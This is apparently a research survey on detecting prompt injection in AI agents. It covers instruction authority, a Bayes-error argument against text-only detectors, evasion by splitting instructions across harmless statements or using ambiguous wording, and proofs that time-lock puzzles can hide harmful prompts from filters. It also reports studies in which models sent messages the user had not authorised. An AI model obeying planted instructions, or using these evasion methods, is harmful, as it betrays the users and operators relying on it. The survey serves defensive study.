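In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of business e-mails they built to differ in one clause. In one version, the clause claims that the recipient's e-mail assistant already has permission to reply. In the other, it typically makes an ordinary request or says that an automated reply is fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard could barely distinguish the two kinds of e-mail, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.43 and 0.59.

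This is weaker evidence than it looks. The assistant should reply to both versions if the user asked for replies, and to neither if the user asked only for a summary, so even a detector that tracked authority perfectly would fail to separate them. The test shows that these classifiers don't pick up false claims of permission, which Meta didn't design Prompt Guard 2 to detect.

### A way to measure effect

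Zverev and colleagues put a number on how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. For a task s, a piece of data d and an extra request x, which they call a probe, they compare what the model does when the probe is in the data with what it does when the probe is in the instruction:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

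D measures how much the two sets of possible outputs differ, and E averages this over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that simply joined its two inputs would behave identically in both cases and score 0. A model that never carried out requests in data would usually score high.

Nobody can compute this exactly because a model has too many possible outputs. The practical version uses a witness, a word that the model will almost certainly produce if it carries out the probe and almost certainly won't otherwise. "Murder" is the witness for the question about crows. The score is the share of probes that fail to produce the witness when they are in the data, out of those that produce it when they are in the instruction.

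On 9,160 test items, nine models available in 2024 scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). Of the probes it could carry out at all, even the best model carried out more than a quarter when they appeared in the data. These models are now old, and their scores don't show how current models would perform.

A high score doesn't necessarily indicate good judgement either. Gemma-2B produced the witness for only 36.7% of probes placed in the instruction, and Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models separate well partly because they struggle to do two tasks at once. The score also counts it as a failure whenever a model carries out a probe in the data. That is right for a sentiment classifier, but a user who wants an agent to follow the instructions in a document needs the opposite behaviour.

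An effect-based detector would also have to get its training labels from the particular model it protects, and an update to that model could make some of those labels wrong.

### Where the theory of speech acts transfers

People phrase their requests to chatbots in the variety of forms that speech-act theory describes. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, labelled 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations, half from 2023 and half from 2025. About 98% were directives, but only 34.1% of the directives from 2023 and 28.0% of those from 2025 contained an imperative. The share of indirect forms rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. Most of the rest were plain questions asking for information.

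The conventional requests that a classifier could most easily learn became rarer. Prompts like "Can you translate this song?" fell from 83 to 51, while sentence fragments rose from 42 to 89. Prompts that consisted only of material such as pasted lyrics or code, with no instruction, rose from 38 to 75. Among prompts that set a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Follow-up turns such as "Continue" account for part of this drop, but the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%.

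The sample shows that form is a poor test of whether text is a request, even when users plainly address the text to a model. Pasted lyrics work as a request because the user has put them where requests normally go. The same lyrics would not be a request on a web page the agent happened to read. The sample can't show that individual users changed their habits, because ChatGPT gained many new users between the two years and people choose which conversations to share.

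The distinction between using and mentioning words also applies to prompts. Šekrst and Karlić had language models do a first round of labelling on prompts that users had originally typed as requests. Some of these prompts had set off the models' guardrails, so the researchers told the models that the prompts were samples to study, not instructions to follow.

### Where it strains

Searle and Grice described a speaker who means something and a hearer who works out what. Daniel meant his message for a person. The model was at most an overhearer, yet it acted as if he had addressed it. His message had the effect of an instruction, though he didn't intend to give the model one and had no authority to. It wasn't a prompt injection, because he wasn't trying to steer the model. A detector for hostile intent would therefore be right to pass the message, but the unwanted e-mail would still go out.

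The same words may also function as a command to one model but not to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models 100 e-mail threads in which a colleague requested both an action the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and a message to someone outside the organisation, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

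The colleague's words stayed the same, so if we judge force by effect, their force depended partly on the model. This would be an odd thing to say about people, since a soldier who ignores an order has still received one.

### What gives an instruction authority

Siu and colleagues formalise authority in their definition of indirect prompt injection, which occurs when an agent acts on an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's objective. "Bake at 350°F" isn't an injection because following it helps to cook the dish. If an agent summarising messages finds and follows an instruction to e-mail all customer data to a stranger, that is an injection because the source is unauthenticated and the action doesn't help to summarise the messages. The definition relies on ideal functions that trace each instruction to its source and judge each action, which real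 systems can only approximate.

In one example from Siu and colleagues, an agent ordering ingredients finds an instruction on the recipe page to use a particular payment card. They call this a violation, since only the user may choose the card, but they also say that the purchase serves the user's objective, so by their definition it isn't an injection. Their general test for a secure action has the same gap. The test requires every action to serve the objective, and it accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action does so, which means the check on sources never rejects anything further. Only a separate check on data permissions could catch the card instruction. The planted sentence in the report example might pass in the same way, because the user did want the document's instructions carried out.

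*Beyond Instruction Override* avoids this by asking the narrower question of whether the source has authority over the particular decision. A buyer may describe the damage but not set the refund. A recipe may specify the oven temperature but not which card to use, and an outsider may not choose where the report goes. Users rarely spell out such limits, so the benchmark states them in every user request. This makes the labels clear but excludes cases in which the agent would have to infer the limit.

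Privacy scholars have a more general account of how such limits arise, called contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is proper. Landlords expect tenants to disclose their finances, for example, but colleagues don't usually ask each other about their salaries. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each norm with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may flow).

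*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in temporal logic, a logic for statements about the order of events. Its norms can allow or forbid a flow of information and can refer to past and future actions, so software can check some questions of compliance.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from what an agent may disclose to what it may do. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The report example fits their scheme like this:

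| Parameter | What it means for an instruction | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | The document's author, or the outsider |
| Recipient | Who receives the result | Whoever controls the address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The people and business in the report |
| Information type | What action or transfer it involves | Sending the completed report |
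| Transmission principle | What authority the action has | The user's request, to summarise or to carry out |

The sentence itself specifies only the action. Compared with the authorised case, the summary has a different transmission principle, and the planted sentence has a different sender and recipient. Identifying these differences is more useful than saying "context matters", because a builder then knows which information a detector lacks.

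The context needed to judge an instruction may not be available. People disagree about norms, and an agent often can't check a claim about who sent or approved something. Users also leave the limits of their permission vague, so an agent may have to infer them from experience. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 300 scenarios in which a user let someone else ask the agent for certain kinds of help, without listing what was excluded. With no earlier requests to learn from, three models carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of requests that fell outside the permission. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. A detector that sees one message at a time can't use this history.

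### The rule that outside material may never instruct

A defender can avoid these judgements by treating all outside material as having no authority to instruct the model. Any instruction in an e-mail or web page is then unauthorised, so a detector only has to find instructions. Zverev and colleagues took this position in 2024, pointing out that databases have defences against commands hidden in data and that processors can mark regions of memory as non-executable.

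One advantage of the rule is that no story in an e-mail, however plausible, can change the e-mail's status. Another is that developers can build the distinction into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. It divides the numbers for every data token into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently in instructions and in data. The surrounding software decides which tokens are data, and an attacker can't change that by imitating the markers between sections.

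After ordinary training with no attack examples, this change raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, with little loss of usefulness in most models. Average attack success on the text part of the BIPIA benchmark fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On a harder set of attacks, it fell only from 45% to 36%. The method is for systems in which the role of each input is known in advance, such as an e-mail client that always treats messages as data. For a product that only summarises or translates, the rule has very little downside.

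Ignoring all outside instructions does much more harm when the user asks an agent to follow a document. The agent can't bake at the stated temperature or send the genuine report, because both instructions come from outside. Skills, a type of extension for agents, would be useless. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that skill files consist entirely of instructions, so the question is whether any are bad. Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on separation, now argues, together with Bagdasarian, that strict isolation also blocks useful facts. If an e-mail truthfully says that a department head has approved a travel refund, an agent that may not rely on outside text has to ignore the approval.

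Even when the user wants only a summary, a detector that enforces the rule by deleting every instruction would lose information, such as the line about where completed reports go. Training the model to read instructions without obeying them avoids that loss in principle, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found problems with SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had authorised only reading, the original Llama model replied to 49.8% of the neutral e-mails and SecAlign to 85.1%. In a separate test on 4,300 e-mails with injections, neither model obeyed the injected instructions, but Llama followed an order to report suspicious content in 89.8% of cases and SecAlign in 54.6%.

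Those results are stronger evidence against SecAlign's training than against the rule, because a model that followed the rule would not have sent the replies. They come from one defence on one base model, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian can only guess at the cause.

A defender could soften the rule so that a document's text counts as instructions once the user says to carry it out. The recipe and the genuine report would then work, but so would the sentence the outsider planted, because the user's approval covers the whole document. To exclude that sentence, the system would have to judge what each part of the document is allowed to decide, and the rule was attractive mainly because nobody had to make that judgement.

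## Formal analysis: what a classifier that sees only the text cannot do

A defender who lets an agent follow some outside instructions has to decide which ones have authority, and the text of an instruction is often not enough to decide this. It follows from probability theory that this ambiguity limits every context-free classifier, however large or well trained.

### The lowest possible error

Let X be the text a detector receives and C the context it doesn't receive, such as the user's request, the text's real author and the permissions in force. Let Y be 1 if the text is an unauthorised instruction to the agent and 0 otherwise. A sentence in a document that the user only wants summarised counts as 0, because it is addressed to other people. The usual formulation, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes, omits C and has the detector predict y from a prompt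 x.

Suppose a detector receives the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below" 100 times, and an outsider planted 10 of those copies. The input is the same every time, so the detector can't flag only the planted copies. Flagging every copy would raise 90 false alarms, and tossing a coin for each copy would give about 45 false alarms and 5 missed attacks. The detector makes the fewest errors by passing every copy, which misses all 10 attacks.

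The same reasoning applies to any text x. A detector that flags x is wrong with probability 1 − P(Y=1|x), and one that passes x is wrong with probability P(Y=1|x). The best detector picks the smaller of the two for each text, and its average error is

L(X) = E[ min( P(Y=1|X), 1 − P(Y=1|X) ) ]

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. More training data or a bigger network can bring a detector closer to L(X) but never below it. A detector that also receives the context has its own limit:

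L(X,C) = E[ min( P(Y=1|X,C), 1 − P(Y=1|X,C) ) ]

L(X,C) is never higher than L(X), because a detector with context can ignore it. In the report example, a detector given the real author's identity would make no errors.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 sentences from an agent's incoming mail, 9,000 are plain information and 200 are open overrides, which tell the model to drop its instructions and are all hostile. The other 800 are ambiguous. Forty of them are hostile, and nothing in the wording separates those 40 from the other 760.

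A text-only rule that allows no false alarms can flag only the open overrides. It catches 200 of 240 attacks, or 83%. To catch the remaining 40, it has to flag all 800 ambiguous sentences, which produces 760 false alarms. That is 19 false alarms for each extra attack caught, so flagging the ambiguous sentences makes sense only if a missed attack does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm.

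Now suppose the attackers notice and move all 240 hostile sentences into the ambiguous group.

| Text-only rule | Caught before the move | Caught after the move | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag open overrides only | 200 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0 |
| Flag open overrides and all ambiguous sentences | 240 of 240 | 240 of 240 | 760 |

The move defeats the first rule and has no effect on the second. But the second rule flags 7.8% of harmless sentences, which few operators could tolerate. At that rate, the agent in the earlier clean-utility example would complete about 47 of 100 ordinary tasks instead of 70, even if each tool output were a single sentence.

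Most operators would choose a rule between these two. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can raise about 97 false alarms, and it can use this allowance by flagging ambiguous sentences at random. It then catches about 205 of 240 attacks before the move and about 31 afterwards.

Overall accuracy barely changes. The first rule classifies 99.6% of the sentences correctly before the move and 97.6% after it, although its detection rate falls from 83% to zero.

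If attackers switch to ambiguous wording, their success rate could fall even as detection drops to zero, because a target model that obeys an open override may not act on a vague remark. The example assumes that attackers can say what they need in ambiguous words, which is easier for "send the report here" than for an elaborate series of commands.

### How much context can add

Information theory gives a way to measure what the context contributes. The entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the text is known. It is 0 when the text settles the label and 1 when the two labels are equally likely. The conditional mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that the context removes:

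I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

In the example before the move, plain information and open overrides have no uncertainty left, and each ambiguous sentence has 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The average over all 10,000 is 0.023 bits, which is the most information any context could add.

Two old inequalities connect these quantities to errors. Robert Fano proposed a lower bound on the error in 1952, and according to *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013), Kovalevskij was the first to derive an upper bound, in 1965. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) combines the two for problems with two labels. With h(L) for the entropy of an event that has probability L, they are

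H(Y|X) ≤ h(L(X)) and L(X) ≤ H(Y|X) / 2

For the worked example, the bounds put the lowest possible text-only error between 0.22% and 1.15%. The true value is 0.40%, or 40 unavoidable misses in 10,000. With context, the upper bound becomes (H(Y|X) − I(Y;C|X)) / 2, so it falls as the context supplies more information about the label. If the mutual information I(Y;C|X) is zero, the context doesn't change any of the probabilities and can't reduce the error.

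A positive value doesn't guarantee fewer errors. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that mutual information and accuracy have no one-to-one relation. Suppose the detector learns whether each ambiguous sentence came in an existing e-mail thread. Of the 600 that did, 12 are hostile, and of the 200 that didn't, 28 are. Thread status is therefore informative, but hostile sentences are a minority in both groups, so the rule with the fewest errors still passes all 800 and makes the same 40 errors as before.

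The thread information is still worth having if missed attacks do more harm than false alarms. Flagging the 200 sentences from new threads catches 28 attacks and produces 172 false alarms. Without the thread information, catching 28 attacks would produce about 532 false alarms.

### Instructions divided between harmless statements

A text can get past a detector that examines it in pieces, even when the whole text contains everything needed to judge it. Suppose a stock-keeping agent reads a long document with "Blue items count as finished" near the top and "Finished items get thrown away" near the end. The definition and the policy are each harmless alone, but together they imply that the blue items get thrown away.

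Detectors often score long texts in segments and take the highest score as the score of the whole. The text detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, works this way with overlapping windows of 512 tokens. The method suits an injection in one place, because surrounding harmless text doesn't lower its score.

Let f(x) be the score of segment x, t the threshold above which a segment is flagged, and A and B the two statements about blue and finished items. Many harmless documents contain only one of these statements, so a detector that avoids false alarms must have f(A) ≤ t and f(B) ≤ t. But then a document with both statements also passes, because the larger of f(A) and f(B) is at most t. Any threshold low enough to flag the pair also flags at least one of the statements wherever it appears alone. Overlapping windows help only if both statements fall inside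 the same window.

Adding the scores instead of taking the maximum doesn't solve the problem either. Take two more statements, "Green items count as finished" and "Finished items get shredded". A document with just the two definitions implies no action, and neither does one with just the two policies. If the detector passes both documents, the four scores add up to at most 2t. Pairing the blue definition with throwing away and the green definition with shredding gives two documents that do imply actions. Flagging both would require the same four scores to add up to more than 2t.

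Neither proof applies to a detector that processes the whole document at once, provided it can draw the inference. Such a detector still faces ambiguity, because a genuine stock manual might well contain both statements. If the statements arrive in separate e-mails, the detector also needs access to the rest of the session. Experiments are needed to determine whether target models actually combine such statements.

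Checking a document in segments can raise the risk of false alarms even when no instruction is divided between segments. If each segment of a harmless document has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of at least one. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests defences on long texts, found no detector with a good balance of missed attacks and false alarms across the several segment sizes it tried.

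Filters on a model's output have a similar problem. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks for harmless components in separate conversations and assembles them into something the filter would have blocked. The filter checks each output without access to the plan that connects them. In this case the user has to know how the parts fit together, whereas in the example of the blue items the target model assembles them.

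### Where the limit is weak

The Bayes error depends on the stream of text and is close to zero where ambiguous text is rare. If the worked example had only 80 ambiguous sentences, 4 of them hostile, the rule with no false alarms would catch 200 of 204 attacks, or 98%.

In some tests, the attacks seem to have been easy to tell from harmless text. The *BrowseSafe++* text detector is built on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters and receives only the page. At thresholds chosen to keep false alarms rare, it flagged between 0.8% and 1.3% of harmless pages. If the test had equal numbers of harmless and attacked pages, its scores imply that it caught about 97% of attacks in raw HTML and about 83.5% in two simplified versions of the pages. *BASIS* (2026) presents a detector that uses the target model's attention patterns, so it isn't context-free, but its near-perfect results on every model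 and task suggest that the attacks in its tests were also easy to distinguish.

These are good results for the attacks tested, and a builder who expects similar attacks should take them seriously. But they can't show how much ambiguity a working agent meets. If a benchmark gives each distinct text only one label, a classifier that sees only the text can in principle label every example correctly. To measure the effect of ambiguity, a benchmark must include the same text with different labels in different contexts.

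Documents also contain much of their own context. A heading can show that an imperative belongs to a recipe, and an introductory phrase can show that an employee is quoting a suspicious message. Since a sentence is part of its document, the Bayes error for whole documents can't be higher than for isolated sentences, and it is often much lower.

The argument from identical texts applies to documents, even though long documents are rarely the same word for word, because P(Y=1|x) concerns the different ways a text could have come about. A report template with a planted address may be exactly what an honest colleague would have written, even if only one copy exists. An attacker who controls a whole page can also write the heading and the introductory phrase, and so has much more control over the evidence than one who can only add a comment to somebody else's page.

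The proof that context can't hurt assumes that the detector knows how context and labels are related, and attackers can change that relationship. Suppose a detector flags every open override and ambiguous sentence that doesn't come from a colleague. If all the attackers are outsiders and all the harmless ambiguous sentences come from colleagues, it catches all 240 attacks with no false alarms. If the attackers then forge a colleague's name on every message, it catches none, while the text-only rule would still catch the 200 open overrides.

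A more careful design would let the sender's name clear ambiguous sentences but never clear explicit overrides. If every name were forged, it would do as well as the text-only rule, and if every name were genuine, it would catch everything. Only trials can show how much of the possible gain is achieved by real context-aware detectors, such as the one Liu and colleagues built.

### Published impossibility results on filtering

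Two groups have published proofs that certain filters for language models can't work. Whether these proofs rule out a particular detector depends on their assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues give two proofs. The first uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. A filter that must judge what submitted code would do therefore can't be right about all code. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, although checking what programs do is hard in practice too.

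Glukhov and colleagues' second proof covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its output in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the user may have a decoding method the filter lacks. It also requires the filter to treat an encoded forbidden text as forbidden whenever the recipient can decode it. Any permitted output could then be a forbidden one in code, so a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing. This standard is severe because any possible code counts against the filter, however unlikely it is. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that only needs a low error rate. Glukhov and colleagues also say that this proof doesn't cover filters on a model's input.

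Input filters are the main subject of Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their central theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but which take a set amount of computing to solve. The classic version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes, r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r again and again, t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. Whoever chose n knows the primes and can first reduce the enormous exponent 2^t to one no longer than n itself. The answer then takes a few thousand multiplications, even if t is a billion.

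In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving a puzzle. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A specially built model recovers the puzzle, solves it and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

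Other theorems in the paper strengthen the filter or move it:

| What the filter checks | How powerful the filter may be | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts, when attacker and model share a secret key | Any polynomial running time | One-way functions |
| Prompts, when the model has published a public key | Any polynomial running time | Public-key encryption |
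| The model's outputs | More powerful than the model, but still polynomial | Time-lock puzzles |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the attacker and the model share a long enough key, they can hide a single harmful prompt without relying on any unproved assumption.

Ball and colleagues prove that some models exist for which no external filter works. This is narrower than their conclusion that external filters can't make a model safe. They concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Ordinary target models don't search every prompt for hidden puzzles. They reply that some weaknesses in cryptography looked artificial at first but later led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. That is a reason for caution with untrusted models, but it doesn't show that a detector will fail to protect a model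 whose developer isn't working with the attacker.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

Several results from autumn 2026 concern the hardness of problems like these. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

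None of the theorems by Ball and colleagues assumes that hypothesis. One-way functions need only resist polynomial-time algorithms, and the new 3-SAT algorithms are far slower. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the new algorithms also give nothing new for some other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman. A proof that P equals NP would eliminate one-way functions, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that the hundreds of results OpenAI released earlier that month did not bring an answer to that question any closer.

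Time-lock puzzles are a less clear case. Anyone who can factor n can take the same shortcut as the puzzle's maker. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reported factoring an 896-bit challenge number with Claude in September. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, described cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit numbers but considered 2,048 bits and above secure. Those advances alone would only force puzzle makers to choose a larger n.

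Then on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, so it isn't publicly known whether puzzles based on RSA still work.

Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Discussing the news from November, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that two structured forms of the problem no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the attack is impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, adds that Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers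 on either kind in mainstream use. Puzzles based on unstructured lattices therefore remain plausible. If RSA were broken, the main theorem would still hold as long as another kind of time-lock puzzle could replace the RSA-based one in the proof. Ball and colleagues discuss this replacement but don't work it out in their main construction.

### Why hidden content differs from ambiguity

The Bayes error doesn't depend on how hard anything is to compute, so it would be the same even if every one of these assumptions failed. In the time-lock proof, a filter with enough computing time could find the harmful request, because it is present in the prompt. Anyone can read the sentence in the report example at once, but no amount of computing on its words will reveal who planted it.

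Hiding a single prompt with a shared secret key is closer to the Bayes bound. Without the key, the prompt has essentially the same distribution as innocent prompts, so a filter couldn't tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. The key corresponds to the missing context C. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about encoded outputs also depends on information the filter lacks about what the recipient can decode. In both cases the missing information would reveal a concealed message, whereas an ambiguous instruction is already visible and the missing information is whether its author has the authority to give it.

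## Tests of people and language models: how well implied requests are recognised

The accuracy a classifier loses without context depends on how often real text is ambiguous, which no theorem can establish. Studies of human readers give a first idea of how often that is. If people who know the situation are still unsure whether someone has asked them for something, a classifier that receives only the words is unlikely to do better.

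### Shopkeepers on the telephone

*Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) reports five experiments on 950 merchants in the San Francisco area. A caller telephoned each merchant, asked one question and wrote down the reply. A merchant who answers "Yes" to "Do you close before seven tonight?" treats it as a question, one who answers "At six" treats it as a request for the closing time, and one who answers "Yes, we close at six" responds to both.

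The wording strongly affected how merchants replied. Of 30 merchants who heard "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", 29 gave only the time and nobody said yes first. When the caller asked whether the shop closed before seven, 13% answered only that question, 57% answered it and added the time, and 27% gave only the time. When she asked 100 liquor merchants to tell her the price of a whiskey, none replied with only "yes", but when she asked whether a bottle cost more than a certain amount, 22% said only yes or no.

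Clark also compared "can you" with its literal equivalents in telephone calls to banks. When the caller asked for the interest rate on savings, about 16% of clerks answered the literal question if she began "Can you tell me", compared with 35% if she began "Are you able to tell me". Almost all the clerks in both groups gave the rate. The less conventional wording made the request sound more like a real question, but clerks answering a bank's telephone still understood it as a request.

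Two experiments varied the context. The caller told half of 100 liquor merchants that she wanted to buy some bourbon and the other half that she had $5 to spend, then asked them all whether a bottle of bourbon cost more than $5. Half of those told that she wanted bourbon answered the literal question, compared with two-thirds of those told that she had $5. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the share of merchants who gave the price was nearly the same in both groups.

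In the other experiment, a caller asked restaurateurs, "Do you accept credit cards?", and 46% of those who said yes went on to say which ones. When she asked others whether they accepted "any kinds of credit cards", 85% of those who said yes named the cards. Of the 16 restaurants that took no cards, six volunteered that they accepted cheques, which nobody who took cards mentioned. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense. The caller wanted to know how she could pay, so a "no" turned her question into a request for alternatives. What she was asking for depended on a fact about the restaurant that she didn't know when she spoke.

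Clark concluded that listeners use at least six sources of information to recognise an implied request. Four are in the wording: whether this is an established way of asking, whether the phrase is idiomatic, whether it contains a marker such as "please", and how fully it spells out the action. The other two are how obvious the answer to the literal question is and what the speaker seems to be trying to achieve. The evidence for some of these is thin; the effect of "please", for example, was not statistically significant. But the general division between wording and context is plausible. In Clark's example, a taxi passenger who says "Grand Central Station" has made a complete request, while someone who wants a lift from a stranger in the street has to put nearly everything into words.

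About half of the merchants responded to the possible request in "Do you accept credit cards?", but Clark thought that all the merchants were probably somewhat unsure whether they had heard a request, and that some added the information in case the caller wanted it. If so, a training label of either "request" or "no request" leaves out the listener's uncertainty.

These conditions were easy for the listeners. A restaurateur knows roughly why strangers telephone, whereas an agent's inbox contains messages with many purposes. The replies measure helpfulness as well as understanding, since a shopkeeper may mention the closing time without thinking anyone asked for it.

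### Three annotators and an archive of office e-mail

E-mail is closer to what an agent reads, and indirect requests seem to be especially common in it. Lampert, Dale and Paris (*Detecting Emails Containing Requests for Action*, 2010) cite earlier research that found more indirect speech acts in e-mail than in other media. They wanted to build a tool that would alert busy office workers to requests, and they needed people to label real messages as training data. They took the messages from the Enron archive, which contains about 250,000 e-mails from the American energy company once duplicates are removed.

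Their definition of a request was an utterance that places an obligation on a recipient to schedule something, do something or reply. In Lampert, Dale and Paris, in *Requests and Commitments in Email are More Complex Than You Think*, three annotators applied it to several samples. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (A − R) / (1 − R)

A is the share of items on which annotators agree, and R is the share on which they would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For requests, kappa was 0.78 in the first sample of sentences and 0.80 in a second, after the annotators received fuller guidance on indirect and conditional requests. It was 0.84 when they only had to decide whether a message contained a request.

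Those are good scores, but the disagreements followed a pattern. Lampert and colleagues sorted them into eight kinds and made a rule for each.

| Disputed case | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One request made twice | A hint, followed by the same request in plain words | Mark both sentences |
| Meeting announcements | A notice giving a time and a room | Always a request to attend |
| Pleasantries | "Let me know if you have any questions" | Not a request, if the whole message shows it is only a courtesy |
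| Requests not to act | Asking someone not to share a computer | A request |
| Instructions for later | What to do if there is a fire | Annotator decides from the context |
| Attachments | "Please see attached" | A request only if the message text asks for something |
| Reported requests | "Paul asked if you could…" | Annotator decides from the context |
| Promises on behalf of others | A manager writes that an assistant will send a document | Also a request to the assistant, if the assistant receives the message |

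Some of these rules are definitions that another team could reasonably choose differently. Others depend on facts that the sentence doesn't contain. When a manager tells a client that an assistant will send a document, the message is an order to the assistant only if the assistant was copied on it. For emergency instructions, the annotators considered how likely the emergency was. A fire drill notice seldom counted as a request, while steps for logging in to a new account usually did, because the reader would probably follow them soon.

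A larger sample produced more disagreement. In the 2010 study, three people labelled 664 messages, with the full text of each message and a detailed set of rules. Their kappa was 0.68, and all three agreed on only 505 messages. One annotator dissented on each of the other 159, so the average annotator disagreed with the majority on 8% of messages.

Before training their classifier, Lampert and colleagues dropped the 24% of messages on which people disagreed, a common way to keep noisy labels out of the data. This also removed hard cases from the test, so the classifier's 83.8% accuracy applies only to the remaining messages. A detector's test score can overstate its accuracy in the same way if its developers discard the examples their annotators disagreed on.

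The first version of the classifier was right only 72.3% of the time, on a sample in which 52% of messages contained a request. Many of its errors came from signatures and from quoted replies, where a request is often one the sender had received rather than made. A second program then identified the lines the sender had written and removed most other material, which raised accuracy to 83.8% and cut errors by 41%. This program improved the results by using the layout and wording of the message to work out roughly who was speaking to whom.

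The same filter also caused about 5% of the remaining errors, because people sometimes delegate a task by forwarding somebody else's message. Lampert and colleagues still left forwarded text out because including it made the overall results worse. Their classifier would therefore have missed the forwarded customer e-mail in the earlier example.

The features the classifier relied on fit the linguists' distinction between conventional requests and one-off hints. With the irrelevant parts of the messages removed, the most useful features included "please", question marks and "let me know". The classifier reached 80% accuracy using just the ten best single words, the ten best word pairs and simple counts such as message length. Implicit requests accounted for about a fifth of the errors. That is only about 16 cases because there were so few messages, but these are the requests that are hardest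 to detect from wording.

### What the rest of a thread adds

An e-mail is often easier to understand after reading the one it answers. Carvalho and Cohen (2005), in *On The Collective Classification of Email "Speech Acts"*, tested whether this context also helps classifiers. Their messages came from business students who ran simulated companies in teams for 14 weeks, and the labels covered acts such as requesting, proposing, committing to something and delivering information. People agreed on these labels about as well as in the Enron studies, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.85.

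The acts followed one another in regular ways, with deliveries often coming after requests and commitments after proposals. A classifier that had only the labels of the neighbouring messages, and none of the words, could predict some acts better than chance.

In practice the neighbours' labels are unknown too, so Carvalho and Cohen first estimated every label from the words alone. They then revised each estimate using the neighbours' estimated labels, starting with the most confident, and repeated this 60 times. In an initial test, they trained on one team's messages and tested on another's. Agreement with the human labels improved for every act except proposals, which barely changed, and deliveries, which got worse. Deliveries got worse even when the classifier received the neighbours' true labels, because they follow almost any kind of message, so the previous message is little help in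 predicting them.

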